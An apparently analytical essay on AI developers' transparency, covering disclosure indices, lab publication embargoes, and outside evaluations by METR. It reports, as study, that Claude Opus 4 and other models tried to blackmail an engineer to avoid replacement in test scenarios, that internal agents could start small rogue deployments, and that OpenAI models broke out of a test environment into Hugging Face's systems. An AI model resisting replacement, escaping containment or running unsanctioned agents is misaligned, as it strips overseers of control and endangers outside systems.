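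Telling these explanations apart would require seeing how a company reacts when lower-ranked companies improve. A company that cares about its rank should disclose more to stay ahead, while one that only weighs the drawbacks of each disclosure should not change what it discloses. The three editions of the index cover different companies and questions, and are too few to show which happens.

Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Their scores were 11 points apart, so they could have matched on at most 89. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two, one for a policy on deleting user data and one for a programme that pays people to report flaws. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Two companies that sell similar products and fear the same rivals might well decide independently to disclose the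 same things.

Microsoft, also a member of the forum, declined to take part and received no score. Declining is a more reliable way to avoid a low rank than disclosing more, but it works only if the researchers are willing to leave the company out. They considered Anthropic and xAI too important to omit.

A company's transparency may also depend on its customers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more reason to ask questions, because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. If so, they are the kind of sceptical buyers that disclosure theory describes.

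But comparing averages isn't a fair test, because the three top scorers are not frontier developers and have less to protect. Amazon, the largest of the four, scored only 39, two points below Google. Anthropic also doesn't fit the theory. Wan and colleagues class it as a mixed company because it has a consumer app, but it earned most of its revenue from businesses in 2025 and still disclosed almost nothing about how it built its model. Business customers may ask about safeguards and data protection but care much less about the training method.

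### Who answers the Future of Life Institute

Companies have cooperated more over time with another index, which collects different information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, surveys companies for its AI Safety Index. The latest survey's 35 questions mostly concern whistleblowing, outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety teams and plans.

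| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | No answer | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | Answered | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | No answer |
| Meta | No answer | No answer | Answered |
| DeepSeek | No answer | No answer | No answer |
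| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | No answer | No answer |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | No answer |

The Future of Life Institute received answers from three of seven companies in summer 2025 and five of eight that winter. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented the winter result as a win for transparency. In summer 2026, five of nine companies answered, according to the institute's most recent *AI Safety Index* (2026).

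Proprietary costs could explain why Anthropic now answers this survey although it stopped writing reports for the Stanford researchers. A company can describe its whistleblowing policy without helping anyone train a better model. The survey is also shorter, and answering it counts as one of the 37 indicators on which the institute's panel grades companies. But Anthropic sent neither a report nor a survey response in the first half of 2025, so it may simply have changed its mind since then about indices in general. A new edition of the Stanford index would help show which explanation is right.

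A panel of seven outside experts reads the evidence on each company and gives the company a letter grade in each of six areas. The panellists decide how much each indicator matters, and the institute averages their grades. In summer 2026 Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute takes sides in the debate over AI risk. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute. Some panellists have also campaigned publicly on AI risk. Their judgement of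 the evidence may still be sound, but a panel less worried about extreme risks might have graded more generously.

Small changes in the grades mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between the last two editions because its score fell from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28. Larger changes are hard to interpret too. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 in the edition for which it stopped answering the survey. This may be because its practices got worse or because the panel had less information. DeepSeek's score fell by slightly more, although it hadn't answered the survey for either edition. The later edition also had two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new panellist.

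The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The broad ranking seems more reliable, since the same three companies led both editions by a wide margin. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades alongside the companies' weakened pledges, and such coverage gives companies some reason to care about their grades. For a researcher, the survey answers are probably more useful than the letter grades, because the institute publishes them in full and others can hold a company to what it wrote.

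None of this puts much pressure on companies to disclose capabilities research. In summer 2026 Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade any company got in any area. The ten indicators in that area cover topics such as the standing instructions a company gives its model, incident reports and positions on regulation. A few months earlier, it had earned three of the 34 points available in the Stanford index for explaining how it built its model.

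## Company publication policies and the reasons given for withholding

Anthropic scores so low on explaining how it builds its models largely because it chose not to publish that kind of work, a policy it announced in 2023. OpenAI, Google and Meta have moved in the same direction. Their leaders cite competition, safety or both. A company could keep its training methods secret for either reason, so that secrecy doesn't show which one matters more. How a company handles other findings is better evidence of motive. For example, a company that cared only about safety would publish evidence that its own model misbehaves, while one that cared only about profit would hide it.

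### From the transformer to GPT-4

Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) as a better way to translate text. They reported that it beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by more than 2 points of BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, and took much less time to train. They also released their code. Google could hardly have known from translation scores that the same design would power a rival's chatbot five years later. A company that has unknowingly given away something so valuable has a reason to withhold any research that might prove valuable, which is far more than the research it already knows to be valuable.

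In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected to put more weight on sharing research about safety, policy and standards. The charter didn't mention competition as a reason to publish less.

Five years later competition came first. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons for omitting nearly every technical detail. The report does contain one substantial piece of capabilities research, in a form that gives little away. Shortly after training began, OpenAI's staff predicted how low GPT-4's loss would end up. They fitted the curve

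L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models, where L is the loss, C is the training computation and c is a floor that no amount of computation can break through. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the prediction was very accurate. But the published chart measures computation in units of GPT-4's own total. Readers can see that the forecast worked without learning how big the training run was.

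Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that competition was a bigger reason than safety for withholding research. In an interview with Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, he called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" and expected that to change as models grew more powerful. He made the same point in a recorded conversation, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), saying that the field was in a competitive phase and that models weren't yet capable enough for safety to be the reason for closing them. People seldom volunteer the less flattering of two motives, so this is strong evidence about OpenAI in 2023. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because Sutskever left the company in 2024 and models have become far more capable.

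OpenAI has since become more open in one respect: in August 2025 it released two models for anyone to download, though with little information about their training data. Altman had hinted at open models in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for the company, none of which concerns publishing research, although he promised to be transparent about when and why the principles change.

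### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google tightened its rules in stages. Its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff in February 2023 that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to the Washington Post. Two months later, Google merged its Brain team, where several of the transformer's inventors had worked, with DeepMind.

On April 1, 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had further tightened its rules on publishing research. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The embargo covered work that the company considered "strategic", mainly on generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. A current researcher told the Financial Times, as quoted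 in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Their accounts are good evidence that the rules changed, especially as the company partly confirmed it. But they don't reliably show how often the rules stop a paper, because DeepMind employs thousands of people, and those who leave over a policy are more likely than their colleagues to talk to a reporter about it. At least five other outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the Financial Times, so they add no independent evidence.

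*Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) announced Nicholas Carlini's move from DeepMind to Anthropic four weeks before the newspaper's report. Carlini studies the security of AI systems and led the team that recovered part of two OpenAI models. He wrote under his own name that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, whatever the rules said. He noted that he might have seemed to outsiders to be publishing just fine, so a count of his papers would not have shown the change. Carlini gave no details of particular disputes, so his account supports the general direction of the newspaper's story but not the six-month figure.

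A policy aimed at protecting Gemini could still let DeepMind publish work like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because AlphaFold would not help anyone build a rival to Gemini. DeepMind would also still gain prestige from publishing such work. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, went further than the evidence when she told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules.

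### Anthropic's policy

In Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company explained that it generally doesn't publish capabilities work because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. It presented its steady output of safety research as its contribution to the field. A year later, a different reason appeared in the press. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, reported that Anthropic was still committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capabilities findings "for competitive purposes". (Albergotti also asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, and got a look that suggested the question was crazy.)

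Both reasons can be sincere, but they have different implications for products. A company that only wanted to avoid speeding up AI would also be wary of releasing models that beat everyone else's, because rivals respond to those too. A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained, under *Anthropic’s Core Views on AI Safety*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating progress by racing each other. Anthropic has since released models that led the field. It argues that it can't study the safety of the most powerful systems without building them. Building them takes a great deal of revenue, which depends on having something rivals lack. On this strategy, the safety mission itself gives the company a competitive reason for secrecy.

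In late 2026 Anthropic published its loss curve but not the methods behind it. It said it redacted METR's October assessment because rivals could use the information. That reason fits either motive equally well.

Carlini probably gives the clearest description of Anthropic's policy. People there told him they regard training the best models as product work, which they don't publish, and safety as research, which they do. He admits he may have received special treatment. The policy also depends on staff being able to tell safety work from product work, and that distinction is hard to draw for methods like training with human feedback.

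### Meta and the Chinese developers

In early 2024 Albergotti called Meta "the lone outlier" among the large companies, because it still published its research and gave away its Llama models. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter that Meta could give its models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without publishing its weights.

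Zuckerberg cited safety in his 2025 explanation, but Meta's commercial position had also changed. The company had spent enormous sums on researchers and chips, and Llama 4 had disappointed many developers. The theory of proprietary costs predicts that a company will stop giving models away once it hopes to have one good enough to charge for.

Chinese developers have continued to publish their methods. In December 2024, DeepSeek described the architecture of its V3 model in detail and reported that the final training run used 2.8 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million. A month later it described how it had trained R1 to reason, and that work has since passed peer review at a journal. In 2025, Moonshot AI explained how it had stopped the Muon optimiser from destabilising a very large training run, a practical problem that rivals would otherwise have had to solve themselves.

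DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued for openness in comments to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024. He said that secrecy protects a company only temporarily against a disruptive technology, that a company's real advantage lies in what its team learns, and that openness attracts talented people. A trailing company has more reason than a leader to believe this. Openness also helps Chinese companies win foreign customers, who may be unwilling to send data to servers in China but can run a downloaded model on their own servers.

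Chinese companies' openness has limits. They keep their data recipes private, and in September 2025 Alibaba offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service. If Chinese companies catch up with the leading American companies and then publish less, that would suggest they were open mainly because they were behind.

### Publishing what models produce

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that its AI had produced. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes some of them, including methods for multiplying whole numbers and for computing the Fourier transform in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Most experts had believed that n log n was the minimum for multiplication.

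Mathematical results are close to ideal for a secretive lab to publish. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that found it, so the lab can get scientific assessment of its output without explaining how it trained the model. The results are also good advertising. Outsiders learn less about the model's reliability, because a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve or how much computation it used.

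Labs tend to publish the mathematics their models produce while withholding how they build the models, but they disclose less of a model's output when that output is itself capabilities research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini to improve computer programs, is an early example. In 2025 DeepMind published the system's new mathematical constructions in enough detail for others to check. It also announced that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important piece of Gemini's training code by 23% and cut the total training time by 1%, but it gave little detail beyond these figures. Labs seem to withhold results that would help a rival train a model, whether a person or an AI discovered them. As AI does more of the labs' research, they will keep more of their models' output secret.

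### Reasons that have nothing to do with safety

The argument that publishing would give away a company's advantage holds only if rivals lack the information, could use it, and wouldn't soon discover it anyway. All three conditions are likely to hold for a new data recipe, but less likely for a parameter count, which is little help to a competent rival deciding what to do next.

Fear of lawsuits is a better explanation for secrecy about data. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model listed the training datasets, including one with a large collection of pirated books. That July, authors suing Meta for copyright infringement relied on the list in their complaint. Less than two weeks later, Meta's Llama 2 report described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The report was probably nearly finished when the authors sued, so their lawsuit may not have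 caused the change, but artists and programmers had already sued other AI companies. Such cases can be expensive. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one about pirated books.

No company is likely to admit that it withholds details of its training data because of legal risk. When Vincent asked Sutskever about this, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He didn't reply when asked whether the data contained pirated material. Legal risk would also help to explain why even companies that release their models' weights don't say what data they trained on.

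Some research goes unpublished simply because writing papers takes time. Turning an internal result into a paper can take weeks of extra experiments, and many results are too minor to justify it. Anthropic researchers have said privately that teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. That effort probably explains a large part of all unpublished work, including safety work. It can't explain embargoes, in which managers delay papers that researchers have already written.

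### The safety case for secrecy

The argument from misuse is strongest when publication would help attackers more than defenders. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out the conditions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publication helps attackers if they have the skill and resources to use the information and would not have found it themselves. It helps defenders if it leads more people to look for a solution, and if a good solution exists and can spread quickly to everyone at risk.

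Computer security researchers usually favour disclosing software flaws, because a company can write a fix and send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting that custom, because some uses of AI exploit people or institutions, which nobody can update quickly. If a paper explained how to make a model much better at designing pathogens, better vaccines and hospital defences might take years to arrive.

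Secrecy could also help a careful leader stay ahead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness about science and source code could make the race closer when developers most need time for safety work. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a leader that published a method would shrink its lead and take fewer precautions. In practice, a less careful rival might also overtake it.

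The argument about theft is that publishing a method makes it available at once to every military and intelligence agency, including those that would otherwise have had to steal it. Theft is a real threat. In January 2026, for example, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China.

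Together, these arguments are serious. A lab can't take back a method after publishing it, so it has a reason to wait if it is unsure whether the method will prove dangerous, even if it doesn't believe that today's models are catastrophically dangerous.

### Objections to the safety case

OpenAI's first major attempt at withholding a model for safety now looks mistaken, even to OpenAI. In February 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, then released it nine months later. Altman now calls the worry "misplaced", although he credits it with leading the company to its strategy of releasing models gradually. The episode shows that a lab's own forecast of harm can be badly wrong, though it doesn't show that later warnings are false. Outsiders can't check such forecasts when the company keeps the evidence to itself.

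The misuse argument also applies much better to weights than to methods. Sutskever defended GPT-4's secrecy by citing the dangers of open-sourcing extremely powerful models. Anyone can run downloaded weights on rented hardware, but a description of how to train GPT-4 would have been useful only to organisations that could spend tens of millions of dollars on computation, which few criminals can. The case for secrecy is stronger when a method makes training drastically cheaper, because many more people could then build dangerous models. The misuse argument gives little reason to withhold the number of parameters in a model that is already on sale.

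Users can't easily predict where a model will fail if they don't know what it was trained on. After GPT-4's release, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, compared the model to a self-driving car whose makers won't reveal whether it has trained in snow. Sutskever conceded that letting more people study the models had merit, and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access.

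Bostrom's argument fails if the leading company uses its lead to build more powerful models, because that does not improve safety. The argument is also weak when several labs are only weeks apart, because none of them has much of a lead to protect. Bostrom also thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good in every respect, and he worried that secrecy could let a small group monopolise the benefits of AI.

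Withholding papers achieves little if spies can steal the same information from a laptop. Zuckerberg made this argument for open models in 2024, noting that a model fits on a thumb drive and that most technology companies are not set up to stop a determined foreign government. This limits the case for secrecy to companies with very good security, because a company with poor security keeps its methods from universities and small rivals while the best-funded adversaries get them anyway.

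### Where safety and profit conflict

| Finding | A company that cared only about profit would | A company that cared only about safety would |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train models | Withhold it | Usually withhold it |
| A safety technique that also improves the product | Withhold it, at least for a while | Usually publish it |
| Evidence that its own model misbehaves | Withhold it | Publish it |
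| A flaw in a rival's model | Publish it, unless it feared retaliation | Warn the rival, then publish it |

According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If this is true, the motive was commercial, because no safety argument justifies hiding an unflattering comparison. Such a comparison doesn't explain how to cause harm, and it may help customers choose a safer product.

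The claim about OpenAI's flaws is more surprising, since one would expect Google to want to publish them. ITdaily reports that DeepMind wanted to avoid appearing hostile. Each lab can find embarrassing flaws in the others' models, so all of them may be better off with a tacit agreement not to publish them. The Financial Times also quoted a person close to DeepMind who denied that it blocks papers about security flaws and said it routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problems. Carlini's paper on OpenAI's models came out in 2024, while he still worked at DeepMind, so any ban was not absolute. This fits both the denial and his account of having to push papers through.

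In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Many news reports treated this as a defect peculiar to Claude. The next month Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers, and in one scenario Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials. Anthropic, which had looked for the problem and reported it, got most of the bad publicity for a flaw that its competitors shared. Other companies could reasonably conclude that it is better not to publish such tests, or not to run them. Anthropic does benefit from a reputation for candour, because it markets itself on safety.

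Former OpenAI employees have described similar pressure. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, wrote on leaving in October 2024 that its constraints on publishing had become too much for him, although he considered some constraints reasonable and had helped to write them. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that more people there worked on safety than outsiders might think, but that most of their work went unpublished. A former policy researcher said anonymously that papers were much harder to get approved if they described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee said that the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024, had mostly been free to publish.

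According to these accounts, a good deal of safety research stays inside OpenAI, but they don't show that the company suppressed it. French-Owen's statement is equally consistent with engineers being too busy to write, and a rule against describing problems without solutions could be a sincere attempt to make papers useful. The named witnesses are more credible because they risked their professional reputations, but like the anonymous ones they could see only part of a large company. A list of completed safety studies, with the date and reason for each decision not to publish, would be stronger evidence, but no lab has released one.

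A company that mainly fears embarrassment could still share its safety findings with rivals in private. The Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Such exchanges would spread some safety knowledge between the labs, but they wouldn't help the public judge the labs' models. They also wouldn't work for a safety technique that gives a company a commercial advantage, because the company would want to keep it from rivals.

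### Evidence from self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars face a similar choice about whether to share their records of crashes and near-crashes, which could make every company's cars safer. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people in 2023 who worked with such data, each from a different organisation. Six worked in the traditional car industry and six in specialised autonomous driving, and three of the 12 had academic affiliations. The interviews lasted 50 to 90 minutes.

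All the interviewees saw the benefits of sharing data. One found it crazy that so many test cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data over and over. The interviewees also thought the usual objections to sharing were manageable. For example, companies already blur faces to protect privacy. Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that privacy is sometimes used as an excuse.

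The main obstacle to sharing the data was that it would reveal how a company works. The events a company chooses to record show what it considers dangerous. The format and labels give clues about its sensors and machine learning, including unannounced prototypes. A collection of failures shows where its cars still go wrong, and may raise questions about who is legally to blame. One interviewee's team had learned to search for images of a person lying on the ground, because that often meant a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist, and sharing the resulting dataset would reveal that idea.

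The data were also expensive to produce. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label them. Interviewees therefore regarded knowledge about safety as private property, and many believed their own company was ahead in some crucial part of it. "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage," one said. If companies overestimate how special their data are, they will share less than is in their own interest.

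AI labs face some of the same difficulties. A set of prompts that reliably breaks a model's safeguards, or the examples used to train it to refuse dangerous requests, would reveal a lot about the lab's methods. But a lab can often describe a failure without releasing the data behind it, as Anthropic did with blackmail. Many of a lab's safety findings should therefore be easier to publish than a car company's crash records. However, regulators can take a car company's vehicles off the road, and the public can see a crash. If companies in that position still treat safety knowledge as a trade secret, AI labs are unlikely to share theirs freely without some outside pressure.

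The study can't show how common these attitudes are. Sandhaus and colleagues found the interviewees through their own professional contacts, and people willing to discuss confidential practices with a researcher are probably more open than their coworkers. The industry as a whole may be more secretive than the sample. The interviewees also gave a Western view, and most were engineers or researchers, who knew what the data would reveal but may have known less about why executives refused to release them.

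Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share data with academic partners, because this would bring their company some prestige with little exposure to competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that universities could act as intermediaries, receiving limited data for a specific safety purpose. They add that academics should refuse any agreement that doesn't let them publish enough data for others to repeat the work. That condition would be the hardest for a company to accept, since it would make public some of the information the arrangement was meant to protect.

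## Outside evaluators with access to company information

METR tried to be this kind of intermediary in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its staff test their best internal models and answered questions about unpublished information. In return, METR let each company decide which of its information to publish and leave the pilot without the public finding out. On those terms, the companies accepted a good deal of scrutiny of what their models do and how the companies use them, but much less of how they train them.

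### How the pilot worked

Evaluators usually test a single model shortly before its release, so they can miss risks from models that a company uses only internally. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a different plan. METR would assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, then combine the results into a public judgement about the industry. The pilot looked at the four weeks from February 16 to March 16, 2026, and had four steps:

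1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered a questionnaire about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company went through the non-public information about itself and approved what METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response, but it didn't need their approval.

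A "rogue deployment" is a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. Those agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for a company's approval, so the company could suppress a conclusion it disliked without disputing it. In the pilot, a company could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about itself, but METR decided what to conclude.

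METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This gives readers some basis for judging how much the redactions matter, because METR had seen the redacted material. But METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

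METR also explained how its need for good relations with the companies shaped the work. That need was one reason METR offered them the right to leave silently, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This seems right, because METR depends on the companies for access to unreleased models, which its donors can't provide. METR acknowledges on its website that the companies also give it tokens for running their models in its research.

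Dropping a claim that is both weak and marginal is ordinary caution. Avoiding comparisons between companies does more damage, because unravelling starts when the best firm sets itself apart. If METR gives one verdict on the whole industry, a company with excellent safeguards gets the same public result as a company with poor ones. A weak company then risks little by taking part, but a strong one gets little reward for being better.

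### How silent exit biases the record

Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies and finds serious weaknesses at four, or 40%. If three of those four withdraw from the report, it will cover seven companies and show serious weaknesses at only one, or 14%. Even if every statement in the report is true, readers will get far too good an impression of the companies examined.

| Rule for leaving | What the public report shows | What readers can work out |
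|---|---|---|
| Nobody may leave | Serious weaknesses at 4 of 10 | The true rate |
| Companies may leave, but the evaluator names them | Serious weaknesses at 1 of 7, and three names | The true number is between 1 and 4 of 10 |
| Companies may leave silently | Serious weaknesses at 1 of 7 | Nothing about the missing companies |

When the evaluator names the companies that left, sceptical readers can assume the worst about all three, so a company gains very little by leaving. A company that leaves silently avoids this suspicion because, much as in Dye's model, nobody can distinguish it from one the evaluator never approached.

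Companies in METR's pilot could leave at any point until they approved the release of non-public information. METR had written its private reports by then, so a company could learn what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay. If companies had to commit before the testing began, their decisions would depend less on the findings, although a company that already knew its safeguards were poor could still stay away.

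Outsiders can't tell whether any company left the pilot, because the report would list the same four participants either way. This can be unfair to companies that did nothing wrong. For example, METR's website names Amazon as a fifth company with which it has piloted risk assessments. Amazon may well have taken part in a separate project, but because participants had the right to leave this pilot silently, readers can't rule out that Amazon joined it and withdrew.

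If a company with worse safeguards had dropped out, METR's warning that agents could have started a small rogue deployment would still stand. But the bias weakens METR's reassurance that a large one would have failed, because that might not have been true at the missing company.

Allowing silent exit may still be better than forbidding it. Suppose that without it only five of the ten companies had agreed to take part, all of them confident of a good result. The report would then show no serious weaknesses, which is even more misleading than showing them at one company in seven, and the four weak companies wouldn't have received private reports on what to fix. METR's choice seems defensible for a first attempt, but it will be harder to defend if governments and investors start to rely on these reports.

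### Questions METR could not ask

The companies also limited the assessment in advance by restricting which questions they would answer. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) says that METR had to work out what argument it wanted to make about risk before seeing the evidence, then write questions whose connection to misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) would be obvious at a glance. METR could not ask open-ended questions such as "describe your training process in detail", so it had little chance of discovering a problem that nobody had thought of.

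METR could ask whether a model reasoned in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read, because such a model would be much harder to monitor. All four companies answered that they didn't use architectures of this kind, and METR published the answer. This disclosed a little about their capabilities research, and a rival might be glad to know that none of the four had adopted the design. The companies probably agreed to the disclosure because the question was clearly about safety and the answer revealed very little.

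Employees at each company passed METR's questions up to their managers, lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and METR received what Cotra calls "a Very Official Response". For months, until the companies had finished their redactions, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Many new considerations came up once the group could talk to more of their peers. Scientists normally get such criticism while they can still change the study.

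Under these rules, evaluators have to decide which parts of the full description of a training process are relevant to risk before they have read it. The companies' caution is understandable, since most of the description would have nothing to do with risk.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed almost the opposite. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither has to cut corners for fear of the other. Cotra calls "total research transparency" the heart of the plan. Roughly, everyone can see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or the design of a model, and can run any experiment that one researcher can run. Only model weights, customer data and a few other sensitive items stay protected.

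The two governments would use this openness to see each other's research, object to anything that looked dangerous, and perhaps agree to ban it. Outside scientists wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts would matter, and they could discuss what they found with anyone from the start. Rules would also be easier to enforce. If a company obeyed the wording of a vague rule but broke its spirit, researchers at competing companies could point this out immediately, and they have the expertise and motive to do so. Cotra adds that a company would find it much harder to build a secret loyalty to itself into a model that a government or an army depends on.

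In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, put transparency second among its principles, after buying time. He contrasted transparency with AI projects keeping secrets for competitive reasons.

Cotra likes the idea but acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up "ludicrously valuable" intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. No company would do this alone, so the plan depends on governments imposing the same rule on everyone at once.

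Even then, companies would have less reason to look for better methods, since Arrow's dilemma applies in full when every discovery becomes public immediately. That would probably count as an advantage under the plan, which calls for most progress to come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, and governments can count chips much more easily than ideas.

A more serious objection is that people outside the agreement could read the research too. The plan concedes that algorithms are hard to contain and that total transparency means not trying to contain them. If someone found a drastically more efficient way to train models, a group with a small hidden cluster of chips could use it. Supporters can reply that, with everyone watching, governments would notice a dangerous line of research early and stop it. This works if the danger is visible before the method is complete, but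 a ban can't undo the publication of a full method.

The plan also relies on the agreement holding. If it collapsed after a few years of everyone sharing every method, the two countries could end up in the kind of close race Armstrong and colleagues warn about. And transparency covers only research that governments know about, so inspectors would still have to look for secret projects.

Cotra thinks the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, and sees METR's job as building a prototype.

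### Evaluators who work inside the company

Several arrangements would give outsiders more than a questionnaire and less than everything. They differ in what a company gets from them and in how much it can keep from the public:

| Arrangement | What the company gains | What it risks | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot | Outside scrutiny without a public ranking | An unflattering verdict on the industry | Any non-public fact about itself, or its whole part in the report if it leaves |
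| Embedded assessment | Early warning of weaknesses | Leaks of methods, and damaging findings | In the OpenAI review described below, almost any non-public information |
| Audit, as its advocates propose it | A verdict that customers, investors and insurers can use | A finding that its safety claims are false | Sensitive details in the public version |
| Testing before release, with set levels of access | A more accurate picture of a model's dangers | Clues to the model's design | Deeper access, or more time |
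| Government testing | Expertise and official goodwill | Exposure of secrets to a possible regulator | The test itself, while it is voluntary |

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get much the same access as an employee, usually while working in the company's offices. Regulators in other industries already work this way, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts two such reviews of AI companies' internal systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents. An Anthropic staff member had suggested the project, and METR included the findings in its Frontier Risk Report.

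The second review followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to work at OpenAI for two days but stayed for six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to address gaps in their draft. They couldn't question the model involved. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and gave much of this work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

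Their published report describes in detail their methods, evidence and the limits on their access. But OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. So the length of a report doesn't reliably show how much control the company had over it.

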